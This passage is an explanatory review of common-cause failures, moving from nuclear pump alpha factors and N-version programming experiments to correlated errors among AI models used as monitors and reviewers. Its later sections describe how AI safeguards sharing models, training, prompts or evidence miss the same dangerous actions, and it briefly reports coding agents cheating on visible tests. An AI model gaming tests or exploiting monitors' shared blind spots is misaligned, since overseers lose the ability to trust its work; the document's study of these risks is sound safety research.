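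The shared fraction also depends on the cause. For the same pumps failing to start, Ma and colleagues give an alpha factor of 0.0152 for failures caused by design, 0.0194 for human actions and 0.0347 for the environment. Each is a fraction of the failures from that cause alone. The overall figure of 0.0107 is an average across all causes, weighted by how often each occurs. It is lower because it also includes faults that arise inside a component, such as wear, and failures whose cause is unknown or fits no other group, and both kinds usually affect one pump at a time.

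Extreme environmental stress, such as debris in the cooling water, has the highest alpha factor of any single cause. Wishart and colleagues report 21 common-cause events and 63.6 independent failures from this cause between 2006 and 2020, and an alpha factor of 0.219, about ten times the average for all causes. They argue that such failures should be left out of the alpha factor and modeled as consequences of the storm or similar event that led to them. A plant model treats the failures that an alpha factor covers as random, able to follow any kind of accident, but these failures happen when such an event is already disrupting the plant. Following their advice would give a lower alpha factor for ordinary conditions and a higher failure probability during a storm.

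### How much evidence is behind a number

The pump estimate is imprecise because it depends on only 4 common-cause events and about 340 independent failures across the US industry in 15 years. Ma and Kvarfordt estimate 0.0108, with a 90% range of 0.0017 to 0.026, so the upper end is about 15 times the lower.

With so few events, the laboratory uses a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a general estimate, called a prior, and adjusts it to the data. The prior here comes from many kinds of equipment and has a mean of 0.0205. It carries as much weight as 0.47 shared events out of 22.9 failure events. The analysts reduced the weight of doubtful pump events and converted those from groups of other sizes into the equivalent for a pair. After that, the pump data added 1.35 shared events and 144.9 single failures:

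(0.47 + 1.35) / (22.9 + 146.2) = 0.0108.

About a quarter of the numerator therefore comes from the prior. For rarer equipment, nearly all of it can.

The turbine-driven pumps in the auxiliary feedwater system are an extreme case. The first version of the 2020 update estimated their alpha factor for failure to start at 0.0057, based on 60 independent failures and no common-cause events. The laboratory then noticed that most of the plants in the sample had only one such pump and so could not have had a common-cause failure. Only five plants had two or more, and none of their turbine-driven pumps had failed to start. Excluding the single-pump plants therefore returned the estimate to its prior value of 0.0205, which is 3.6 times the first figure.

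The estimates also depend on the choice of prior. In *Developing Component-Specific Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, Zhang, Atwood and Ma (2023) replaced the single general prior with separate ones for pumps, valves, strainers, generators and other equipment. According to Ma and colleagues, the new prior means for pumps and generators are 40–70% below the general one, while those for strainers are two to three times as high. They prefer these priors to the estimates by cause, which combine data from dissimilar components. Wishart and colleagues are more critical of the estimates by cause and would treat those with an error factor above 20 as undetermined. About a quarter have an error factor that high, which usually means that the upper limit is more than 20 times the median.

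### Fewer events and a harder estimate

Common-cause failures have become much rarer in the US record. Ma and Kvarfordt count 32.8 events a year in 1997–2001, 21.2 in 2002–2006, 15.6 in 2007–2011, 8.8 in 2012–2016 and 3.3 in 2017–2020. Complete failures, which disable the whole group, fell from 5.0 a year to 0.5.

This looks like real progress. The number of events also fell for circuit breakers between 1980 and 2000, which the NRC's review credits to better maintenance and operating procedures and a greater emphasis on reliability across the industry. But a tenfold fall in the number of events does not mean a tenfold fall in the shared fraction, because the alpha factors would not have changed if single failures had become rarer at the same rate. The general prior for a group of two halved, from 0.041 with data from 1991–2005 to 0.0205 with data from 1997–2015, though the two periods overlap.

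Ma and colleagues describe the decline as one of the biggest problems for future estimates. The laboratory uses the most recent 15 years of data, so each update drops older years with many events and adds newer ones with few. Analysts could keep the old events, but those describe plants with poorer maintenance. Without those events, the estimate depends increasingly on the prior, which itself comes from past failures. A good safety record therefore makes it harder to show how small the shared fraction has become. Ma and colleagues think a new method may be necessary.

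### Which failures count as shared

The number of events also depends on what analysts accept as one. The database has four conditions for a common-cause event:

- at least two components in the same system at the same plant failed or deteriorated;
- they did so close enough together to put the system's task in doubt;
- one shared cause and a coupling factor explain the failures;
- the cause was not a failure of equipment outside the components' defined boundary.

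The last condition would exclude the chemical plant's incomplete log because the log is outside all three safeguards, so a beta factor estimated from such records would not account for it.

Analysts then weight each event by how badly the components had deteriorated, how close together the failures were and how likely they are to have shared a cause. In an example from Ma and Kvarfordt, three components deteriorate but none fails outright. Analysts might count this as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double failure and 0.01 of a triple one.

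Such partial events are common. Only 4 of the 119 circuit-breaker events in the NRC's review were complete failures, and the breakers in many of the others might still have worked, according to a summary by Idaho National Laboratory. Wishart and colleagues found that 53 of the 164 events recorded for all equipment in 2006–2020 involved settings that had drifted out of tolerance. The laboratory counts these events in its yearly totals but excludes them from the alpha factors for particular components because they may not be functional failures.

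Even a well-documented event can be hard to classify. The NRC's review lists a 1983 failure that matches the second Salem event, down to the 25 seconds. One table lists the cause as internal to the component, but the text attributes the failure to a design error. The review also appears to list manufacturing and installation quality as the coupling factor, although the NRC's other reports attribute the event to maintenance. Wishart and colleagues found similar conflicts elsewhere in the database. In one case, the record of the joint event lists a construction or installation error as the cause, while the records of the two individual failures list an inadequate procedure. These labels determine which alpha factor an event affects, and a wrong label could also lead a plant to choose the wrong remedy.

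### Process plants and the checklist

Most chemical and oil companies do not have enough failures of their own to estimate a beta factor. IEC 61508-6, the part of the electronic safety standard that deals with calculation, offers a checklist for choosing one without failure data. Assessors answer questions about the installation, such as whether the cables for redundant channels follow separate routes, whether the channels use different technologies, and whether different people maintain them at different times. Other questions concern the design's complexity, staff training and protection from heat or vibration. Each favourable answer earns points, and the total determines the beta factor:

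| Total score | Beta factor for logic units | Beta factor for sensors and valves |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to just under 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to just under 70 | 2% | 5% |
| Below 45 | 5% | 10% |

These values are for two channels, either of which is enough. The 2010 edition adjusts them for larger groups, halving beta where any one of three channels is enough and multiplying it by 1.5 where two of the three must work. The three-pump record used earlier would give factors of about 0.6 and 1.2, so the standard's adjustments are at least plausible.

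The checklist is useful because it draws attention to coupling factors before anything has failed. A designer can see, for example, that separate cable routes would raise the score. Its weakness is that the points come from engineering judgement. Scoring a plant this way means assuming that twice as many good practices predictably lower the shared fraction, but a high score does not prove that a particular plant's fraction is low.

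Field data suggest that the checklist's estimates can be too low. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, reviewed thousands of maintenance records from oil and gas facilities in 2015 and estimated beta factors above 10% for shutdown valves and gas detectors, higher than the checklist's maximum. If two valves each fail on 1 demand in 100, multiplying their failure probabilities gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail. With a beta factor of 2%, both fail on about 3 demands in 10,000, and with 10%, on about 11.

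SINTEF's values are also well above the US nuclear estimate for pumps, but the two sources cover different equipment under different maintenance, and analysts in each had to decide which failures shared a cause. Neither set of figures can simply replace the other. An engineer who takes a beta factor from a handbook assumes that the plant's equipment and maintenance resemble those of the plants in the data.

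That assumption is hardest to defend for software. The pump and valve figures describe hardware of known types, which often fails because one unit has worn out or become dirty, and these individual failures keep the shared fraction low. Identical copies of a program do not wear out separately, so a beta factor measured on pumps cannot be applied to them. In the 2024 fiscal year, the NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory to explore whether operating records could support common-cause estimates for digital control systems, including redundant software that performs the same function. Ma and colleagues reported in July 2026 that the study was still under way.

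## Why do separately written programs fail on the same inputs?

Software faults are design faults, unlike the wear that disables a single pump. If a program gives the wrong answer to some input, every copy gives the same wrong answer, so running three copies offers no protection. In the beta-factor model, β would be 1.

In the late 1970s Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming. Several teams write the program separately from one specification, a computer runs all the versions on each input, and a voting routine takes the majority answer. With three versions, the system fails only if at least two fail on the same input. If each version fails on 1 input in 1,000, independently of the others, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

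Engineers soon applied the idea to systems whose failure could kill people. The Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs for its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used two for signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the programs disagreed. Supporters also hoped to save money, because a vote among the programs might make up for each one being less reliable and less tested. Some suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers. All these arguments depended on separately written programs rarely failing together.

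### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first rigorous test of the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. The experiment compared 27 versions of one program, nine written by students at the University of Virginia and 18 by students at the University of California, Irvine. The program was part of an imaginary anti-missile system. It read up to 100 radar points and checked 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fitted inside a circle of a given radius, to decide whether to launch an interceptor.

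The students worked from a specification that an earlier project had cleared of ambiguities, and they were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used different tests for each program because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson ran the accepted versions on the same million random inputs and compared all 241 outputs for each input with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Each input represented an unusual radar event, and they estimated that a real system would take about twenty years to encounter a million such events.

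Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, the average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the worst failed on 9,656. To see whether the failures were independent, Knight and Leveson calculated how often two or more versions should fail on the same input by chance. If version i fails with probability pᵢ, then

P(no version fails) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

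They calculated the probability that two or more versions would fail on the same input if failures were independent, by subtracting the probabilities of no failures and exactly one failure from 1. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post that revisits the data, puts the expected number of such inputs at about 127 in the million. The actual number was 1,255, and on two inputs eight versions failed together. The difference was 100.5 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

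The number of shared failures varies widely between pairs, which the total doesn't show. The table lists four pairs, each with one version from Virginia and one from Irvine. The expected number of shared failures is the product of the two versions' failure rates multiplied by a million.

| Pair of versions | Failures of each | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
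| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2.1 | 325 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11.1 | 15 |
| 3 and 24 | 2,297 and 260 | 0.6 | 0 |

Every time Version 8 failed, Version 20 failed too, although their programmers worked at opposite ends of the country. For that pair, multiplying the failure rates gives a joint rate more than a thousand times too low. For the last two pairs, the product is reasonably accurate.

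Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Some were ordinary slips, such as using the wrong variable to look up a coordinate. The shared faults were subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs had to use a comparison function of limited precision, which could give different answers in borderline cases. Three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, and other programmers overlooked one of these cases.

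Versions that shared a mistake did not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, but it made more than one version fail on only eight inputs. The straight-line fault caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and all 37 were on inputs where the first version also failed.

### The dispute over the result

Avizienis and three of his former students at UCLA, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticized the experiment for years. They argued that it had tested a classroom exercise and that a disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered each one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

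Joseph called 200 acceptance tests far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedure would not suffice for such software, but said that the students had tested their own work first and that the 200 tests only screened out unsuitable programs. They also pointed to the programs' average failure rate of 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in Kelly's own experiment, though they acknowledged that the inputs in Kelly's experiment may have been chosen to be difficult.

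Another objection was that the experiment was too small. Its specification was six pages long, whereas a later UCLA experiment on flight control used one of 64 pages. Knight and Leveson replied that both programs were tiny by industrial standards, and that the longer specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the UCLA teams less room to differ.

The critics also said their own results differed, because the UCLA teams had produced only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson considered this the wrong measure, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They found no published failure rates or test of independence for that experiment. A NASA study of 20 versions, in which Kelly took part, included such a test and also rejected independence.

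The critics were probably right that a better process reduces shared faults. Bishop's 1995 survey, *Review of Software Design Diversity*, counts eight groups of similar faults in the Knight and Leveson programs, one of which affected four versions. A later flight-control experiment, with stricter procedures and much more testing, produced two such groups among its 12 programs, and neither affected more than two of them. But the programs still did not fail independently, which limited what voting could achieve.

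In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a vote among three versions cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, or about 17-fold. If the versions had failed independently, their individual rates imply that it would have fallen to about 0.000001. Voting was therefore worthwhile, and Knight and Leveson never concluded that N-version programming was useless. But assuming independence in a safety case would have made the estimated failure rate more than thirty times too low.

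### How difficult inputs make failures coincide

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why separate teams are not enough. If some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, separately written programs will tend to fail on the same ones, even if the programmers never communicate and have different training.

Competent programmers might write many different programs from one specification. The difficulty function, θ(x), is the proportion of all these possible programs that fail on input x. Eckhardt and Lee called it the intensity of coincident errors. The difficulty is 0 for an input that every program handles correctly and 0.5 for one on which half of them fail.

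Now choose two programs at random. Because their authors worked separately, the two fail independently *on any given input*, and the probability that both fail on x is θ(x) × θ(x). To find the rates in use, take the average over all inputs, written E:

P(one program fails) = E[θ]

P(both fail) = E[θ²]

The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives

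P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product of the two failure rates, and the variance is the error from assuming independence. A variance cannot be negative, so the average joint failure rate is never below the product. The two are equal only if all inputs that occur in use are equally difficult.

Suppose 1% of inputs each cause half of all versions to fail, and the other 99% cause no failures. The average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, and multiplying the rates for two versions gives 0.000025. The actual rate at which both fail is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0025, which is a hundred times as high. If the first version fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the second version's chance of failing rises from 0.5% to 50%. Adding a third version would only halve the joint rate, to 0.00125, whereas multiplying three failure rates gives about 1 in 8 million.

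This can matter even when no input is very hard. Eckhardt and Lee considered a case in which no input causes more than a tenth of all programs to fail, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and the average failure rate is about 2 in 10,000. The formula gives a joint failure rate for two programs that is about 145 times the product of their individual rates. With majority voting, a designer who assumed independence would expect to need five versions to bring the failure rate below 1 in a billion, but would actually need seventeen.

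The logic of the task can also make programs fail on the same inputs, even if the programmers' mistakes have nothing in common. Bishop describes programs that output "true" if any one of several conditions is true. A mistake in one condition then affects the output only when all the others are false. Suppose the others are all false for 1 input in 10, and each of two versions gets the remaining condition wrong at random 1 time in 100. Each version visibly fails on 1 input in 1,000, and both fail on 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. That is ten times the rate expected if the visible failures were independent. The launch interceptor program contained many such combinations of conditions. Bishop estimates that they could have raised joint failure rates ten- or a hundredfold and calls the program "something of a 'worst case'", so the students' similar mistakes may account for only part of the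 excess joint failures.

The formula gives an average over all possible pairs, and a particular pair can do better or worse. Versions 3 and 24 never failed together, which is compatible with a difficulty function that varies widely. The formula applies to any components drawn separately from one population, not only programs, so difficulty alone could make two AI models miss the same cases.

### Choosing methods that find different inputs difficult

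In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different languages or algorithms. This is known as forced diversity. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the joint failure rate for one program of each kind is

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

If both teams use the same method, the covariance equals the variance in the earlier formula. With different methods, it can also be zero or negative. It is zero if an input's difficulty for one method doesn't help predict its difficulty for the other, and negative if inputs that are harder than average for one tend to be easier than average for the other.

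To see what is at stake, suppose each method has a hard 1% of inputs that defeat half of its programs, as before. Everything then depends on how much the two sets of hard inputs overlap:

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Joint failure rate | Covariance | Joint rate divided by the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0025 | 0.002475 | 100 |
| 10% | 0.00025 | 0.000225 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.000025 | 0 | 1 |
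| 0% | 0 | −0.000025 | 0 |

If 1% of inputs are hard for each of two programs, and only a tenth of those are hard for both, the programs' joint failure rate is still ten times the product of their separate rates. Multiplying the rates is justified only if the overlap is no larger than chance would produce, which here is 1% of each program's hard inputs.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same formula to an AI model that writes software and another that checks it. The covariance cannot be negative if one underlying property makes inputs harder for both models and an increase in that property never makes an input easier for either. Their misses are then independent at best. Using a different supplier or programming language therefore helps only if it changes which inputs are hard.

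Failures can also be negatively dependent. Bishop reports an experiment on reactor protection software in which some pairs of faults almost never caused failures together. One program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so at least one of the two programs was right on any input.

### Repeats with programs written by AI

Language models have made extra versions easy to produce, and researchers are again testing whether separately written versions fail independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with the original specification. They used five coding agents, tools in which a language model writes and tests code, running 23 models that included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each combination of agent and model wrote the program in Pascal,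 Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Forty-eight passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed, including all 11 that OpenAI's Codex produced. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. This ratio of 3.7 understates the overlap, because one program with 10,469 failures accounts for most of the expected joint failures. Among the Rust programs alone, there were 419 joint failures, compared with about 5 expected.

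Most of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle also contains them. Writing the programs in different languages did not prevent the mistake. Both programs failed at least once in 146 cross-language pairs, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. A few programs also went wrong when comparing angles with limited precision, much as the students had forty years earlier.

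Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three programs and found that voting cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They call this strong evidence for N-version programming. Much of the improvement comes from outvoting the one poor program. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The other groups failed on about 416 inputs on average, so voting gave almost no protection against the shared mistake.

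One specification might be unusual, but the larger study *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. For each pair of faulty programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. For example, if one program fails 4 tests out of 10 and another fails 5, they would both fail the same 2 tests on average by chance.

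On average, 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than multiplying their individual failure rates would predict, and the figure rose to 71.8% on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. The comparison treats all tests within each group as equally hard, so it can't separate the effect of varying difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described from other causes of shared failure.

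Nogueira and colleagues also compared the benefit of majority voting with the benefit expected if the programs failed independently. Groups of three achieved 43% of the expected benefit and groups of five 44%. When all the programs came from the same model, the figures were 27% and 24%. Mixing languages helped less than mixing models, and changing the prompt made little difference. The most reliable pairing of models, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, solved 97% of problems by voting, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98%.

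The researchers then examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most of them had the same underlying flaw. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its contents were arranged. Different failure patterns are therefore weak evidence that two programs have different weaknesses.

### Pairing a human with a model

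People and language models might find different inputs difficult, as Littlewood and Miller's condition requires. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, tested this on three contest problems, using thousands of old human submissions and programs from 14 models. Their system fails only if both programs in a pair fail, so there is no vote.

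For one problem, the program receives two numbers and must examine every number between them. About 43% of the human programs failed on each of 3,725 tests out of 5,000, compared with only about 2.5% for programs from commercial models. Exactly 3,725 of the tests give the larger number first, so many people probably assumed the smaller number would come first. Smaller models that the researchers ran themselves had trouble with the same 3,725 tests.

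The study reports the factor by which using a pair of programs instead of one reduces the failure rate. If the programs failed independently, adding a second program that fails on 1 input in 10,000 would reduce failures by a factor of 10,000. The table compares that factor with the results for two of the problems.

| Problem and failure rate of one program | If independent | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each |
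|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 168 | 3,340 | 6,340 |
| Factovisors, 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 |

Pairs of one human-written and one AI-written program did best on both problems. On the first, their failures were close to independent, and in some groups of programs the covariance was negative, meaning they failed together less often than independent programs would. On the second, multiplying the failure rates would still give a joint rate about 250 times too low. Pairs of AI programs also did worse than pairs of human ones on the second problem, so AI-written versions are not reliably more diverse than human-written ones.

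Almeida and colleagues reached such low failure rates by discarding the worst programs until the average for the rest was low enough. Most of the remaining programs had no faults, so the results depend on a few faulty ones and may mostly reflect a single type of fault. The human programs also date from before AI coding assistants were common. Programmers who now write code with a model's help may make mistakes on the same inputs as the model, which would reduce the advantage of a mixed pair.

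## What makes AI safeguards fail together?

An engineer looking for coupling factors at a power plant can inspect the cables, the cooling water and the maintenance records. Coupling factors between AI safeguards are often harder to see, because many of them come from how companies trained the models. Suppose the chemical plant adds a second AI monitor to check the same actions as the first. The table lists what the two monitors could share and how each shared feature could make both miss a dangerous action.

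| Coupling factor | How both monitors could miss the same action |
|---|---|
| Base model | Both run on one language model, which confuses two chemicals with similar names |
| Training data and methods | They run on models from different companies, but both models learned the same error from public web pages |
| Instructions | Both prompts leave out one type of dangerous action |
| Evidence | Both read the action from a log that omits the dangerous step |
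| Conditions for success | Both work only while plans are easier to judge than to make, and the agent's plans have become too complex |

### A shared base model

All copies of a language model have the same weights, the numbers that hold what the model learned in training, so they all have the same gaps in knowledge. Unlike copies of an ordinary program, they can still fail on different inputs, because their output is partly random and each copy may have its own prompt.

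*Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, published in August 2026, tests this factor directly by varying how much two agents had in common. The researchers registered their hypotheses and sample sizes before collecting the main results. Pairs of agents carried out 18,000 simulated missions in retail and finance, such as applying a refund policy or checking a customer against a watchlist. The first agent handed its work to the second. Ordinary code decided whether each agent had broken a rule, so no AI judge could add its own errors.

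The first agent always ran on Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The second agent ran on the same model for 6,000 missions, on a smaller Mistral model for another 6,000, and on Google's Gemma 3 for another 6,000.

| Second agent's model | Its overall failure rate | Its failure rate when the first agent failed | Share of missions with any failure where both failed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
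| Same model | 37.2% | 92.0% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Smaller model, same company | 50.8% | 97.2% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Model from another company | 36.9% | 87.3% | 79.4% | 107 |

The odds ratio compares the second agent's odds of failing when the first has failed with its odds when the first has succeeded. It is 1 if the failures are independent, and unlike phi it does not automatically change when one agent fails more often. This matters because the smaller Mistral model failed half of all missions, often alone, which lowers the share of its failures that are joint without making the failures less related.

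Using a different model significantly reduced the association in the main experiment and in two other arrangements, where the agents worked separately. Once the models differed, using models from different companies brought no further significant reduction in the main experiment and no consistent one in the others. As a check, the researchers kept two agents in a three-agent arrangement on Mistral Small and changed the third agent's model. The association between the first two did not change significantly in any of 15 comparisons, so the changes elsewhere probably came from the model rather than from drift in the tasks.

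When the first agent had failed, switching the second to Google's model lowered the second agent's failure rate from 92.0% to 87.3%, a statistically significant but small reduction. If the two agents failed independently, the rate would be 36.9%. Some of the remaining overlap may be a cascade, in which the first agent's failure causes the second's, and some may come from types of mission that are hard for every model. The comparison used only one model from each company, so it cannot show that the choice of company never matters.

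Agents that fail more than a third of their missions are poor proxies for safeguards. In a smaller experiment, the first agent ran on Grok 4.5 and failed only 33 of 1,901 missions. The published rates imply that the second agent, which still ran on Mistral Small, failed the same 33 and 80 others. The two agents therefore failed together on 1.7% of missions, about 17 times the 0.1% obtained by multiplying their failure rates. In the main experiment, where failures were common, multiplying the rates for two copies of the same model gave a result that was too low by a factor of only 2.5. A cascade could again account for part of the error.

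### Training that makes different models alike

Companies train their models on much of the same public text and then adjust them with similar methods. An error common in the text, or a habit the methods reward, can therefore appear in models whose developers never worked together.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistake. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choices.

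Models from the same company agreed more often, by 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger one. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed more often, by 13.5 points on the smaller leaderboard and 5 on the larger one. A developer who picks the two most accurate models from different companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

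Some pairs of models made almost identical errors. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not measure how often both are wrong (the joint miss rate). A monitor that can only approve or block an action can miss a dangerous one only by approving it, so two monitors that both miss it always agree. The comparison with one third is also somewhat unfair, because some wrong options are more plausible than others, and even unrelated models would choose those more often. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

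Another of their tests is closer to what a monitor does. It used one model's answers to mark the others', so a wrong answer passed whenever the marker had made the same mistake. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the marker, especially those from the same company.

At the chemical plant, the agent may propose a dangerous action because of a mistake that the monitor also makes. The monitor would then miss a larger share of this agent's dangerous actions than of dangerous actions in general, and a test of the safeguards on standard cases would not show this.

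*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar leniency when AI judges marked written answers. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a smaller Qwen model as correct on 71% of questions and a Llama model on 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after adjustment for accuracy.

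Goel and colleagues also studied whether models become more alike as they improve. Two unrelated models that are each right on 90% of questions will both be right on 81%, so good models agree often for that reason alone. The researchers therefore removed the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The similarity score is 0 for unrelated models and at most 1. The study divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. The models' mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups.

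Variation in difficulty probably does not explain most of this trend, because similarity was only slightly higher on the harder questions. It could explain some of it, since Eckhardt and Lee showed that hard inputs make even unrelated programs fail together. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. This study and the one by Kim and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, so they do not show whether the newest models have continued to converge.

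Models' errors were also highly correlated in a study of forecasting, though the measure used exaggerates the correlation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. The models might have seen some of the outcomes in training, but the correlation was still 0.78 when Spiro excluded the questions where this was likely.

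Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Any two models' errors on a question therefore include the same outcome, and this alone makes them correlated. If two forecasters answered 50% every time, their errors would have a correlation of 1. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters, but that comes from other research, which may have measured errors differently. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared tendency. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible reasons, but the study cannot separate them.

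### The effect of preference training

Preference training can increase the correlation between errors made by copies of the same model. In this stage of training, developers show a model pairs of answers and adjust it to favour the one that a person or another model preferred. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, took published versions of the Tulu 3 model from before and after this stage and had several copies of each answer questions about common misconceptions. The correlation between the copies' errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion, even though the larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%.

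Preference training has this effect because it concentrates a model's answers on those it has learned to favour. Before this training, a copy of the model might give a less common answer that happens to be right. The experiment compares copies of the same model, so it does not show that preference training makes different companies' models converge.

Begin and colleagues did compare four small models from different companies. The average error correlation was 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. They express the loss as an effective number of independent forecasters. For N forecasters whose errors have a correlation of ρ, it is

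N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Ten copies with a correlation of 0.70 are equivalent to 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4, independent copies. Adding copies can never raise this number above 1/ρ, just as adding pumps cannot improve on a single pump by more than 1/β. In trials with 5 to 40 copies, a simulated market based on their forecasts was right 66–70% of the time, no better than a single copy at 70%. This calculation gives the gain from averaging opinions, not the probability that every safeguard misses the same event.

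### Shared instructions and evidence

The same team gave each copy a different role, such as sceptic or subject expert, which lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. But Nogueira and colleagues had found that changing the prompt made little difference to programs written by AI, so the benefit seems to depend on the task and on how much the prompts differ.

Instructions can also cause shared failures. In one of Vaid's experiments on cheating by coding agents, the team instructions included a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, even though they had no teammates and could not see anyone else's work. Of 68 agents who saw an empty team record and were not given the sentence, 4 cheated. Every member of a team received the same sentence, so it was a common cause of cheating before any cheat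 could spread.

Safeguards with different models and prompts can still depend on the same information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) illustrates this with a simulation of three reviewers who vote on risky changes to computer systems, with two votes enough for approval. The table below shows how often the reviewers approved an unsafe change when one faulty source of evidence made it look safe.

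| | All reviewers use the faulty source | Each reviewer uses a separate source |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 97.3% | 6.7% |
| Three different models | 96.8% | 6.7% |

Changing the models made almost no difference, but separating the evidence reduced unsafe approvals more than fourteenfold. If all three reviewers had to agree, separating the evidence reduced unsafe approvals from about 74% to 0.1%.

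He and Yu programmed these faults in, and no language model took part. Each simulated reviewer who saw faulty evidence approved the change with a fixed probability. For faulty monitoring data, that probability was 94%, so a majority would approve with probability

0.94³ + 3 × 0.94² × 0.06 = 0.99.

The program gave the model names almost no influence, so changing them could hardly have helped. The comparison also left out faults shared by every copy of a model. With those faults included, three copies of one model with separate evidence would no longer do as well as three different models. The simulation therefore shows what happens if reviewers usually believe the evidence they receive, but not how often real models believe it.

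He and Yu prepared 120 tasks for real models. In one, an agent proposes to delete a copy of a database. The first of three sources wrongly reports that nobody is using it, while the other two show active connections. A capable reviewer who saw only the first source would have little reason to object, whatever model it ran on. Three reviewers who each saw a different source could outvote the misinformed one if the two with correct information acted on it.

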